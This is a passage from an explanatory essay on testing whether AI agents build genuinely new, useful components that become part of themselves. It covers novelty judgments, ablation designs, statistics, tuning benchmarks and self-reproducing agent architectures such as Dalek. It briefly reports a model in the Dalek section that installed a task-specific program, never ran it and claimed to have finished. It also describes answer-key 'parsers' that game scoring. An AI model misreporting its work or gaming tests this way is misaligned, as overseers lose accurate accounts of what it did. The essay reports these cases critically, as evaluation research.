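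Language models judge novelty badly. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared models with human experts on 1,381 research ideas. The models' reasons closely resembled the experts', but their verdicts differed significantly. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that model judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, contradicting human experts. A model can help find candidate sources for a component, but a person should compare the component with them.

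### Unfamiliar and invented languages

A judge can set a task for which few or no sources exist, instead of searching for a source afterwards. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 short programming problems in rarely used languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Shakespeare, in which a program reads like a play. GitHub, the main public site for code, had about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% of them in the rare languages, even with several rounds of feedback from running the code.

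A few months later, coding agents did far better. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave them a workspace where they could save files and run programs as often as they liked. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, though it had never solved more than five in the earlier study. The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck instead of writing it by hand, and reused parts of these generators in later problems. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the tests. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character output passed.

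Nobody had given the agents generators or told them to write any, so the generators they wrote were new components. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, GPT-5.4's total fell from 79 to 29 and Opus's from 64 to 27.

In another of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems on its own, and still 12 after it received written advice based on Opus's strategy. With a small library of helper code taken from the stronger agents' work, it solved 64, the same as Opus. Opus had built its own helpers, but Sonnet had been given the essential ones, and that difference is visible only in the inventory list of what each agent had at the start.

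These languages are rare but not new. Sharma and colleagues couldn't inspect the models' training data and don't claim that the models had never seen them. The idea of writing a generator may also have come from training. A similar limit applies to *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), in which an agent learned Cangjie, another unfamiliar programming language, by reading its documentation and running code.

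A stricter test would use something the judge invents after the model's training ends. For the archive's agent, a program could randomly choose a header length, an order of fields and a way of encoding the readings, then produce sample files from an instrument that doesn't exist. Nobody could have published a parser for that format, so the agent would have to work out the layout from the files, though it might still remember general techniques such as storing differences.

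Disguising an existing language takes less work. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) did this with human languages by replacing vowels with other vowels and consonants with other consonants, so that a model couldn't recognise the language and answer from memory. Shuffling the meanings of Brainfuck's eight commands would give 40,319 new versions. This would prevent an agent from reciting finished code, but it could still use remembered methods by translating its program back into ordinary Brainfuck.

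### Withholding a concept from training

The most direct way to rule out memory is to train a model without a concept and see whether the model can come up with it. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) did this with the number zero in *Nothing from Something*. They filtered digits and mathematical symbols out of a large collection of web text and trained a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on what remained. They then trained it on 10,000 addition and subtraction problems in which neither the answer nor any of the numbers being added or subtracted was zero. The symbol could still appear at the end of answers such as 10, so the network had been trained on the digit but had never used zero as a number.

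The network learned ordinary sums but failed on sums with zero, and longer training didn't help. A network without the language training also failed, as did two larger models with a billion parameters each. When Zeng and colleagues added 64 examples with zero to the 10,000 sums, the language-trained network got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. It needed about half as many examples as the network without language training.

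In the same kind of test, the network performed better when 4 or 5 was missing than when 0 or 9 was. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it can handle a missing number that falls between familiar ones but has difficulty with one outside their range. All these models were small by current standards, and none could write out intermediate steps or run code, so their failure is weak evidence about what a current agent could do.

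Marosi and Antal (2026) report a more positive result in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They withheld the training signal for particular skills, including how to respond to check in chess. Their chess model ranked the legal responses almost as well as a model that had trained on them. Their model must have acquired this skill from what it had learned about the rest of the game.

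Their other results show that such a test is easy to contaminate. Once the models could train on the withheld material, they needed only a small fraction of the data an untrained model would need, and the fraction shrank as the models progressed. A model with 7 billion parameters learned a withheld programming language in the same way. So a few examples that slip through the filter could be enough to teach a strong model the concept. Developers of the largest models are also unlikely to repeat an expensive training run just to leave one idea out.

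### Problems posed after the training cut-off

A judge who can't control the training data can choose a problem that arose after the data was collected. This rules out a memorised solution to that exact problem, but an old solution may still work. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 95% of 300 quiz clues from shows that aired after its training ended, only slightly below its score on older clues. A new clue can be about an old fact. Similarly, an instrument released last month may save its files in a format from the 1990s.

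Surprisal, a measure of how unlikely each piece of a text is under a given model, offers a partial check on where a component came from. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) used it to compare materials in a training set with those in a test set. The test materials had significantly higher surprisal under two models, and 72.3% of them belonged to chemical systems absent from the training set. With an open model, a judge could compare the surprisal of a new parser with that of well-known public parsers. A high value would count against memorisation, but a low one would be ambiguous, since routine code is easy to predict even when nobody has written that exact program before.

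The judge also cannot assume that a problem is unsolved because a list describes it as open. Sharma and Chopra cite a study of the Erdős problems, a collection of mathematical questions, in which Gemini addressed 13 problems from a database of open conjectures. For 8 of them, it identified a solution already in the literature. Its solutions to the other 5 seemed to be new.

### Is everything a recombination?

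A sceptic may accept all these tests and still object that AI systems only recombine what people have made. The binary parser relies on a known way of storing readings, and the Brainfuck generators use loops and variables that every programmer knows. On this view, a search that finds no source has missed the several sources that the system combined.

The usual reply is that human inventions come about the same way. The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that new technologies are combinations of existing ones, and that each can become part of later ones. A jet engine, for example, combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine. In an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), Boden likewise counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of three kinds of creativity. The second kind explores what an existing style of thinking allows,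 and the third transforms the style so that people can have ideas they couldn't have had before.

This reply answers the general objection, because if recombining known parts ruled out construction, engineers would hardly ever construct anything either. The objection still holds for components that fail the criterion's second condition, such as the archive's chain of ZIP and XML parsers.

Arthur also described a source of novelty besides combination. He held that technologies put natural phenomena to use, and people keep discovering new phenomena. An agent that runs experiments can do something similar on a small scale, while an agent that can only draw on its training cannot. For example, the layout of an invented file format is not in any training data, so a parser that reads it must contain information the agent got from the files.

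The objection is stronger against claims of invention. Scientific reviewers often count recombination against a paper. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) quotes a review that criticised one submission as "primarily procedural integration of existing components" with no new way of learning. Many components that AI systems have built would draw the same criticism, including most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's additions to itself. But the criticism is about originality, and a system can construct a component that isn't original.

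Little direct evidence shows whether AI systems are capable of Boden's third kind of creativity. The zero experiment comes closest to testing it, but its models were too small to show whether current agents are. A developer who claims that a system has introduced a new principle therefore needs to show more than that the system wrote new code. They need evidence that the principle itself is new, such as a search of earlier work by experts who failed to find it.

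## Testing whether a new component does any work

A new component can be useless. The archive's agent might write a parser for a format that never turns up again, or one that only does what the XML parser already did. A new component can even make a system worse. TroVE was more accurate on most subjects when Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped it from using the functions it had written. So a judge who knows where a component came from still has to measure what the system gains from it.

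Comparing scores before and after construction isn't enough to show whether a new component helps. Building the component takes tokens and computing time, and the system might have gained as much by spending them on a second attempt at each task.

### Five runs on one budget

Suppose the archivist has files to test the agent on, some for the agent to study as practice and the rest for scoring. The archivist then makes five runs with the same foundation model, number of tokens and computing time. The tokens and time a run uses for building count towards its total.

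| Run | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Use its four parsers as supplied, and spend any spare budget on more attempts |
| Inventory-only | Also change settings and chain parsers, but write no new ones |
| Constructing | Also write new parsers and keep them |
| Ablated | Carry on from the constructing run without the new parser, but with everything else in place |
| Fresh copy | Start as the original agent plus the new parser, without its maker's notes, on files that no earlier run used |

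The difference between the unchanged and inventory-only runs measures the gain from better configuration. Without the inventory-only run, the archivist would credit this gain to the new parser. The inventory-only run serves the same purpose as random search does in architecture search. If the agent uses the supplied parts poorly in this run, building a new component will look more useful than it is.

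The gap between the inventory-only and constructing runs measures the value of letting the agent build components, but it doesn't show that the parser caused the gain. Each time the agent tests a draft, it gets another attempt and more feedback, so the inventory-only run should be able to call the evaluator just as often. The agent also has to study the binary files closely to write a parser, and what it learns might help even if the parser is bad.

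The ablated run separates the parser's effect from that of everything else the agent acquired. If the score drops to the inventory-only level, the parser was responsible for the gain. But if other code calls the parser, removing it may crash the agent, and the drop then measures the damage from the crash. If the agent has built two similar parsers, removing either one changes nothing, which hides their contribution. The judge also has to stop the agent from writing the parser again. The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations removed parts of its procedure, such as the archive of earlier agents, so they don't show how much any single new function contributed.

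The fresh copy of the agent is needed because a part may only store answers. Suppose the new "parser" recognises each practice file and returns a saved copy of its records. If the scoring files include any practice files, removing this parser lowers the score, so it passes the ablation test. But it can't read new files, so a fresh copy with this parser would do no better on them than the unchanged agent. One of the skills in SkillsBench was an answer key of this kind. An agent can also overlook a good tool, so the judge should check the log to see whether the fresh copy ever called the part before deciding it is useless.

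### Extra attempts and lucky scores

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared systems that write new scaffolds with much simpler methods. Each method had to design a scaffold to help a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Two of the systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, repeatedly rewrote earlier scaffolds. A third, simpler method asked a language model for 50 separate scaffolds and kept the highest-scoring one. Each method picked its scaffold using the 2024 questions, and Gideoni and colleagues then tested it on the 2025 questions.

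All three scaffolds did worse on the new 2025 questions than majority voting, in which the small model answers each question five or ten times and the most common answer wins. The 2025 questions were probably harder, since accuracy also fell by about 5% for majority voting, but this explains only part of the scaffolds' drop of more than 10%. Much of the rest came from luck in the earlier scores, because each method had kept the scaffold with the highest of many noisy scores. Gideoni and colleagues had first scored each scaffold three times. When they scored the chosen ones ten times, even the results on the 2024 questions were lower, and ShinkaEvolve and the 50 separate scaffolds were indistinguishable.

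Gideoni and colleagues reduced the role of luck by rescoring the best 20% of the scaffolds before choosing one. The chosen scaffold did about as well as a vote among ten answers. It may well have been a new component, but anyone who compared it only with an unchanged run without voting would have overestimated its value.

The runs being compared also need matching prompts. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of 26 circles in a square in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three without them. The prompt in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) includes an instruction not to simply import a known model and change its settings. This is a reasonable way to encourage construction, but if only the constructing run gets such a prompt, its score includes the prompt's effect.

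Simple controls don't always match more complex methods. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares ways of writing programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, with 64 proposals per run and ten runs of each method. Evolutionary search kept improving as it used more proposals, whereas repeated prompting gained little after the first few proposals.

### An invented example with 200 tasks

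This example uses invented numbers to consider whether a new component is worth having. On 200 tasks, the inventory-only control solves 94 (47%) and the constructing system solves 104 (52%).

The standard error is the amount by which a result typically varies by chance from one sample of tasks to another. If each run has its own 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) = 0.050, or 5 points.

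The difference is therefore no larger than its standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so it runs from roughly −5 to +15 points. This result doesn't show whether the part is very useful, useless or slightly harmful.

The archivist could have worked this out before paying for the runs. Suppose they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one of 5 points (the power). These two choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, which add up to 2.8. The number of tasks needed in each run is then

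2.8² × (0.47 × 0.53 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

#### Using the same tasks in both runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both systems the same tasks and analysing the difference on each one. Tasks that both systems pass or both fail don't help to tell them apart. Using the same tasks also removes a source of noise, since with independent samples one system may get more of the easy tasks by chance.

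When two systems attempt the same tasks, the standard error of the difference in their success rates depends on how often exactly one of them succeeds. If that happens on a share *d* of 200 tasks, and the success rates differ by 0.05, the standard error is √((*d* − 0.05²) / 200).

| Tasks that only one system solves | Standard error on 200 tasks | Tasks needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (about what chance would give if the results were unrelated) | 5.0 points | About 1,560 |
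| 30% | 3.9 points | About 930 |
| 15% | 2.7 points | About 460 |

In the last row, the constructing system alone solves 20 of the 200 tasks, and the control alone solves 10. Even this difference falls just short of statistical significance. The usual test for paired passes and failures is McNemar's, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for this use. The test ignores tasks on which the systems agree and checks whether a split such as 20 to 10 could easily arise by chance.

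In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that for a typical pair of real models, the variance of the paired difference was about the same as that of a single model's score. In the invented example, this would halve the number of tasks needed, to about 780. Two agents that differ by one component are likely to agree more often than two unrelated models, so comparing them may take even fewer tasks.

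Repeating each task helps too, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. According to Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that would count as significant is about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated attempts.

#### What the task count leaves out

An agent that can read one file from an instrument can probably read the others, so 200 files from ten instruments are not 200 independent tasks. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions could more than triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The same paper uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find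 no difference. The archivist could do something similar by making the inventory-only run twice. If the two scores differ by 5 points, a 5-point gain from construction is weak evidence that the new component helped.

Adding tasks also can't show whether the system builds useful parts reliably. All 200 results may depend on one parser from one session, and another session might produce a worse parser or none. The judge therefore needs to repeat the construction several times before making any claim about the system rather than the parser.

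### Autoresearch against classical tuning

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, released a small program called autoresearch that has become a common testing ground for such comparisons. It gives an agent the training script for a small language model and lets it edit the architecture, the settings or the training procedure. Each trial trains the model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor. The agent keeps the edit if the model's error falls and otherwise goes back to the earlier version. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces part of his announcement and explains that the error is measured in bits per byte of text. This measure doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens, so different designs can be compared directly.

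Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared agents on this task with ordinary tuning software. They automatically extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's script, including network depth, batch size and four learning rates, and chose a range for each. Nine methods each had 24 hours of training time and ran three times. Some could only choose values for the 14 settings, while one agent could rewrite the whole script.

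The classical methods included random search and two methods that learn from earlier trials, TPE and CMA-ES. TPE compares the settings of good and bad trials and proposes new settings similar to the good ones. CMA-ES draws new settings from around a current best guess and learns how far to step and which settings to change together. The starting script had an error of about 0.991.

| Method | May edit code | Best error (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
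|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | No | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Random search | No | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Yes | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | No | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| TPE | No | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | No | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
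| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

The settings-only Qwen agent resembles an inventory-only control, and the code-editing agent resembles a constructing run. The code-editing agent's error was 0.0090 lower than the control's, but TPE's was 0.0136 lower, using the same 14 settings and no new code. The difference between the two agents therefore doesn't show by itself that permission to edit code is valuable. The settings-only agent was a weak control because it settled on a narrow range of values early and did worse than random search. The agents' budgets also differed, since the code-editing agent could write up to 16,384 tokens per reply and the settings-only agent only 2,048.

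Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to classical tuning without closing it. That is a fair summary for Qwen and Gemini, but for Opus 4.6 the gap is 0.0002, with a standard error of about 0.0019 over three runs, so the two methods tied. Results could also vary a good deal within a single method, as the three CMA-ES runs ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829.

The study has one task, and its 24 hours exclude the time the language models took to respond, which if anything favours the agents, but the agents had no access to papers or documentation. A new layer that helps only with longer training may also be rejected after a five-minute trial. A judge would have to read the code-editing agents' edits to tell whether they built anything or just changed settings in a more roundabout way, because the scores don't show this.

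#### What Centaur gains from a language model

Ferreira and colleagues' own method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. On about 30% of trials, the model receives CMA-ES's proposal, its current best guess, its step size and the links it has learned between settings, along with results from earlier trials. The model can replace the proposal and almost always does. CMA-ES learns from the result either way.

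In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also switched every layer to short-range attention, which uses less memory, and the trial gave the best result of the run so far. CMA-ES has no built-in information about hardware or attention, so it would have had to find both changes by trial and error.

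With Qwen, Centaur's lead over TPE is only 0.0005, which could easily be chance. With Opus, the lead is 0.0029, about twice its standard error, which is promising but not conclusive after three runs. Giving the language model more control didn't always help. The average error fell slightly, to 0.9746, when Qwen3.5-27B took half the trials, but rose to 0.9902, almost the script's starting error, when it took 80%. Each of these averages covers only two runs.

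Centaur only chooses from the 14 supplied settings, so the best average in the study came from a system that constructed nothing. The language model helped through the information it supplied about existing options. A developer's report that a language model improved a system on a task like this one is therefore not evidence that the model built a working component.

### When an agent writes the parts and a search chooses them

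Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, divided the work differently. They took models that make predictions from tables, such as house prices from location and size, and split each model into modules for steps such as preparing the data, training and making the final prediction. An agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.8, then wrote alternatives for each module. TPE chose among them and tuned the ordinary settings at the same time.

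The agent never saw the datasets on which Sergazinov and colleagues tested its modules. It had the model's code, a summary of the original paper and a program that checked each module on artificial data. For a standard neural network, it wrote 61 alternatives for predicting numbers and 57 for predicting categories. Each idea needed support from published research, so the modules were mostly known techniques, such as a way of rescaling skewed numbers. Where the agent wrote a working module that the pipeline lacked, it constructed a component by the earlier criterion, though the component was not an invention.

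#### Four datasets with 50 trials each

Sergazinov and colleagues compared this method with autoresearch on four datasets, using the neural network and 50 trials per method. In the autoresearch version, the agent could edit the whole program and saw its validation score after every change.

| Dataset | Better score | Autoresearch | Classical tuning | Agent's modules with classical tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
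| Adult | Higher | 0.8604 | 0.8626 ± 0.0011 | 0.8671 ± 0.0011 |
| Churn | Higher | 0.8560 | 0.8599 ± 0.0018 | 0.8621 ± 0.0031 |
| California | Lower | 0.4589 | 0.4584 ± 0.0036 | 0.4532 ± 0.0030 |
| House | Lower | 31,265 | 31,361 ± 356 | 30,335 ± 201 |

Classical tuning matched or beat autoresearch on three of the four datasets, but Sergazinov and colleagues ran autoresearch only once on each because it cost $20 to $50 per dataset. The differences on California and House are well within the margins for classical tuning alone. Autoresearch was 0.1% behind on average, which is best treated as a tie given how little data there is.

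The agent's modules improved on classical tuning by an average of 1.3% and led on all four datasets. Most of that average comes from the House dataset, where the gain was 3.3%.

#### The larger comparison

The main experiment is closer to the five-run design. It compares tuning over the supplied settings alone with tuning over those settings plus the agent's modules, on 45 datasets. Both use the same search method and number of trials for four of the five kinds of model, so the agent's modules are the main difference.

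The new modules helped most where the original model left room for improvement. On small datasets where the task was to predict a number, the simple neural network gained 3.7% and LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, gained 2.1%. RealMLP, whose designers had already tuned it across many datasets, gained almost nothing, and it lost 0.8% on medium and large classification datasets. The fifth model, TabICLv2, had no tuning in its original form but 100 trials with the agent's modules, so its gain combines the effects of the modules and the tuning. Even when the number of trials was equal, the new modules could increase computing time, making a trial up to 2.4 times as long.

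On 18 datasets, Sergazinov and colleagues also gave the neural network only random subsets of the modules and tuned it again.

| Modules available | Average gain over the original |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.36% |
| 16 | 0.49% |
| 32 | 0.57% |
| 48 | 0.73% |
| All | 1.15% |

The steady rise suggests that the modules help, but the margins on the smaller sets are wide (±0.71 points for eight modules), and the experiment doesn't show which modules mattered. No single module was responsible for most of the gain. On the datasets among the 45 that required numerical predictions, TPE mostly chose different modules each time, and no two winning combinations were the same.

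The agent wrote the modules before anyone applied them to these datasets, so stored answers can't explain the result. The modules served as the new part in the fresh-copy run, working in a system that had no access to the agent's reasoning. Sergazinov and colleagues also repeated the construction step. Claude Code and Codex each wrote five new sets of modules for the neural network, and all ten sets improved on the original, with average gains of 0.78% and 0.97%.

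#### What the hybrid's success implies

On the four shared datasets, an agent that both proposed changes and decided what to try next did no better than classical tuning. An agent that only wrote modules, and left the decision about what to try next to TPE, did better. This suggests that when an agent working alone gets weak results, poor search may be as much the cause as poor modules. An evaluator can check this by running a standard search over the existing options, with and without the agent's modules added.

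Some of the hybrid's advantage may come from a wider range of ideas rather than from TPE, and the comparison can't completely separate the two. For the hybrid, Sergazinov and colleagues asked the agent for a wide range of modules, while the autoresearch agent made one edit at a time and tended to return to the same few techniques.

Other experiments also suggest that the options available to a search may matter more than how it chooses among them. Gideoni and colleagues had three methods search for a better bound in a mathematical problem, and all three stopped at 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem to cover more possible solutions, all three reached 0.3482, where lower is better. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) has a language model, rather than people, change the options on the autoresearch task. The model names the settings to tune, and a statistical model predicts which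 values are worth trying. When progress stopped, the language model revised the list of settings, and progress resumed. The timing suggests that the revision helped, but the extra trials may have contributed too.

A larger set of options also takes longer to search. On TabArena, a separate benchmark where random search replaces TPE, adding the agent's modules lowered LightGBM's rating by 53 points when it kept only its best configuration, but raised it by 7 points when it could combine the predictions of several configurations. The modules were the same in both cases, so a test of whether a component helps also depends on how well the rest of the system can use it.

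## Testing whether the component has become part of the system

A component can be new and useful without becoming part of the system that made it. If the archive's agent writes a parser and leaves it in the folder with the extracted records, the archivist has a new program, but the agent hasn't changed. Writing the parser counts as self-construction only if the parser becomes part of the agent or its successor.

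The judge first has to decide what "the agent" includes. The word "self" doesn't settle this, because it need not refer to a mind. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it in a purely structural sense, for a process that acts on itself. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), people who work on software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that improve something outside the model, such as its prompts or tools, while the model stays frozen. That usage is reasonable if the system consists of the model and its scaffold, but not if "self" means the model alone.

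### Four questions about a new part

An agent can often call code as soon as it has written it. But *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) points out that a file system, a deployment script or a human operator usually determines whether that code becomes part of the agent. Four questions help a judge find out whether it has.

1. Does the part survive a restart? The archivist stops the agent, starts it again and checks whether the parser is still on its list of tools. Xie mentions an agent framework, DeepSeek Harness, in which a package that the model defines during a run exists only in memory and disappears on restart.
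2. Does the system use the part without being asked? The archivist supplies another binary file, doesn't mention the parser, and checks the log. If the agent only uses the parser when a person names it, the parser is closer to a program that happens to be on the same machine.
3. Does a copy inherit the part? The archivist sets up a second agent in the usual way and gives it a binary file. Cloning the whole disk would prove little, because the clone would also contain every temporary file.
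4. Who decided to install the part? It could be the agent, a fixed rule or a person.

The table applies these questions to parts that other systems have made.

| Part | Survives a restart | Used without being asked | Inherited by a copy | Who installed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent's tools | No, the agent discards them after each task | Yes, during the task | No | The agent, after a prompt to make tools |
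| Skills that models wrote in SkillsBench | Yes, into a second session | Often not | Not tested | The test procedure |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine's patch check | Yes, it is in the agent's own code | Yes, after every attempt at a task | Yes, by the agent's descendants | The agent wrote it into the code, and a fixed outer loop kept the new version |
| ASI-Arch's best network layer | Yes, as saved code | No, the models that run ASI-Arch don't contain it | No | Nobody |

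The patch check is the only one of these that clearly became part of the system that made it.

A part can join the system even if a person has to approve it first. An archivist might sensibly review every parser before the agent can keep it, and an approved parser would still survive restarts and carry over to copies of the agent. But the agent wouldn't have completed the whole process by itself, so a finding of self-construction should mention the review.

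### Von Neumann's constructor

In 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that could build a copy of itself, including any additions to its design. Xie sets out its parts. The description lists everything in the machine except the description itself. The constructor builds whatever a description specifies, the copier duplicates a description without interpreting it, and the controller runs the other two in order. The machine may also carry a payload, meaning any other device the description includes.

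Reproduction takes three steps.

1. The controller has the constructor read the description and build a new constructor, copier, controller and payload.
2. The controller has the copier duplicate the description and puts the duplicate into the new machine.
3. The controller detaches the new machine and starts it.

The machine thus uses the same description once as instructions and once as data. Copying the description separately avoids an infinite regress, because a description that also had to describe itself would need to contain a description of that description, and so on. Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide.

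Von Neumann also explained why the machine should copy a description rather than inspect its own working parts. Examining a running machine may change it, whereas a description stays the same while the copier reads it.

More complex machines need longer descriptions, but the constructor can stay the same. In 1995, programmers published the first full implementation of such a machine, which ran on a simulated grid. Its body took up 6,329 cells and its description 145,315.

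New agents at the archive are built from a set of deployment files, which serve as the description in this design. If the binary parser exists only in one running agent, that agent works better, but the next agent built from the files will still lack the parser.

### Dalek

Xie's Dalek, from September 2026, applies von Neumann's plan to agents that run on language models. Its constructor, copier and controller are ordinary programs, and a registry keeps the description up to date. Each group of programs has a ledger, a record of events that the machine can add to but can't rewrite.

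Von Neumann's payload played no part in reproduction. Dalek's payload consists of a language model, which writes new programs, and a tester, which runs them. The model can install a program only by sending the code to the constructor, as an outside user would.

Xie argues that a machine must meet four obligations before anyone can credit it, rather than its surroundings, with keeping its new parts and building its successors.

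| Obligation | What it requires | How Dalek meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Host boundary | Everything that affects a claim about the machine belongs either to the machine or to a declared list of what the host supplies | The host supplies execution, storage and networking |
| Construction language | A finite set of building blocks and rules determines what counts as a machine and how a new part joins it | All parts are either programs or connections, and the machine has fixed commands for adding and retiring them |
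| Admissible transitions | Every permitted change turns a valid machine into another valid machine | Seven rules govern what the machine can do to itself |
| Rule heredity | The rules for building a successor are in the description, so a successor can inherit revised ones | The description includes the construction programs and the runtime, the code that applies the seven rules |

A "valid" machine need not work well. Dalek can lose its ability to reproduce through a permitted change, as one of Xie's experiments shows.

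The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't meet the fourth obligation because its agents can't edit the outer loop that selects parents and keeps their children. In this respect it resembles a virus, which carries its own genes but relies on a cell to build the next virus.

#### A new tool and an inherited one

In one experiment, Xie asked Dalek to write "hello" to a file called `notes.txt` and read it back. The machine had no part for handling files, so the model wrote one. The tester rejected two versions before accepting the third, which was 14 lines long. The constructor installed it under the name `file`, and the model used it to finish the task. The run took about 90 seconds.

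In an earlier attempt, the model wrote a program with the task built into it, installed the program without ever calling it, and reported that it had finished. Xie then changed the instructions so that they told the model to add a general part and use it. Both attempts added code to the machine, but only the second added a part that other programs could use for different files.

Next, Xie had the machine reproduce. The offspring had an identical copy of the tool `file`, but not `notes.txt`, which the tool had written. This matches the difference between a part and the product of a task.

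#### A run to the third generation

In another experiment, Xie told the machine to retire its controller. When then asked for offspring, the machine could not produce any. Xie sent DeepSeek V4 Pro a specification of what a controller must do, without the old code. The model wrote a new controller, the tester ran it, and the constructor installed it. The parent used the new controller to produce a child, and the child used its inherited copy to produce a grandchild. The grandchild had the same controller, but Xie didn't test whether it could reproduce.

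The original controller's code was still in one of the ledgers, but the model had no way to retrieve it. The new version also differed from the original, for example by handling nested file paths. These facts suggest that the model wrote a replacement rather than restoring a backup.

Judged by the four questions, the new controller became part of the machine. It was in the description, the machine used it for ordinary requests to reproduce, and two generations inherited it. It is harder to say who installed it. The model had no permission to change the machine, but it asked for a controller that could start new processes, and the constructor granted the request. The machine's own program therefore installed the controller, but Xie had decided that the machine needed one and what the controller should do.

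Xie tested changes to the runtime separately. A modified controller added a harmless mark to the code that writes the ledgers. The parent's ledgers stayed the same, while the child and grandchild ran the marked version. The test shows that descendants can inherit a changed rule, but Xie wrote the change by hand. No language model has yet rewritten Dalek's runtime from start to finish.

#### What Dalek leaves to the host

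In the experiments, the host was an ordinary computer with Linux, Python 3 and a file system. A person builds the first machine, and parent machines produce the later ones. People also supply the tasks and specifications and judge whether a change was worth making. In a test with three machines, one failed to restart a neighbour because of a badly written command. The machine's model wrote and installed a repair, but only after someone outside the system had found the fault.

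The language model runs on a remote server. An offspring inherits the code that contacts the model, but not the model itself. If the provider shut down that server, every generation would lose its ability to write new parts until someone connected another model.

Xie's paper is a single-author preprint about Xie's own system. Xie published the ledgers, so others can check the recorded steps. The results show that such a system can inherit and use parts it has written. Each experiment with a live model ran only once, so the results don't show how often the system succeeds, and Xie doesn't claim that they do.

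### The seed that designers supply

Thórisson's constructivist programme also faced the question of what a self-building system needs at the start. In *Self-Programming*, Nivel and Thórisson (2009) describe Ikon Flux, a programming language and runtime in which small programs write and modify other programs. They explain that people have to write the first part of such a system by hand because nobody knows how to make one arise spontaneously. This "bootstrap segment", or seed, contains basic concepts, models, internal drives, sample behaviours and some programming skills.

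Loki, a system built with Ikon Flux in 2005, controlled stage equipment during rehearsals and live theatre performances. It ran for 20 days in total and adjusted to the actors and changes in the script. Nivel and Thórisson did not formally evaluate it, so Loki is evidence that the approach could run in a demanding setting, but not that it worked better than an ordinary control program.

Loki could not rewrite all of itself. Ikon Flux hides device drivers and audio and video processing from the programs that do the rewriting. Loki also could not rewrite a large part of the seed, including the internal drives and the code for building high-level structures. It could change how it pursued its goals, but not the drives behind them, which people had set.

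AERA, a 2013 system by Nivel and colleagues, also starts from a seed. Xie says it grows while it runs, adding and deleting parts instead of replacing the whole system.

Thórisson (2020), in *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, proposes that a seed must refer to things the system can observe at "birth", and that anything the system learns about later must share at least one observable or inferred feature with what it already knows. For instance, an agent that can inspect bytes could in principle learn a new file format, but one that sees only file names would have nothing to learn from. Thórisson presents this as a hypothesis based on systems already built.

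### Frozen weights, evaluators and hardware

Most of Live-SWE-agent's seed is in its foundation model's weights, which the agent can't change. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code before the agent began. Because the agent's initial scaffold was very short, a current agent like this one may appear to start from a smaller seed than Ikon Flux did.

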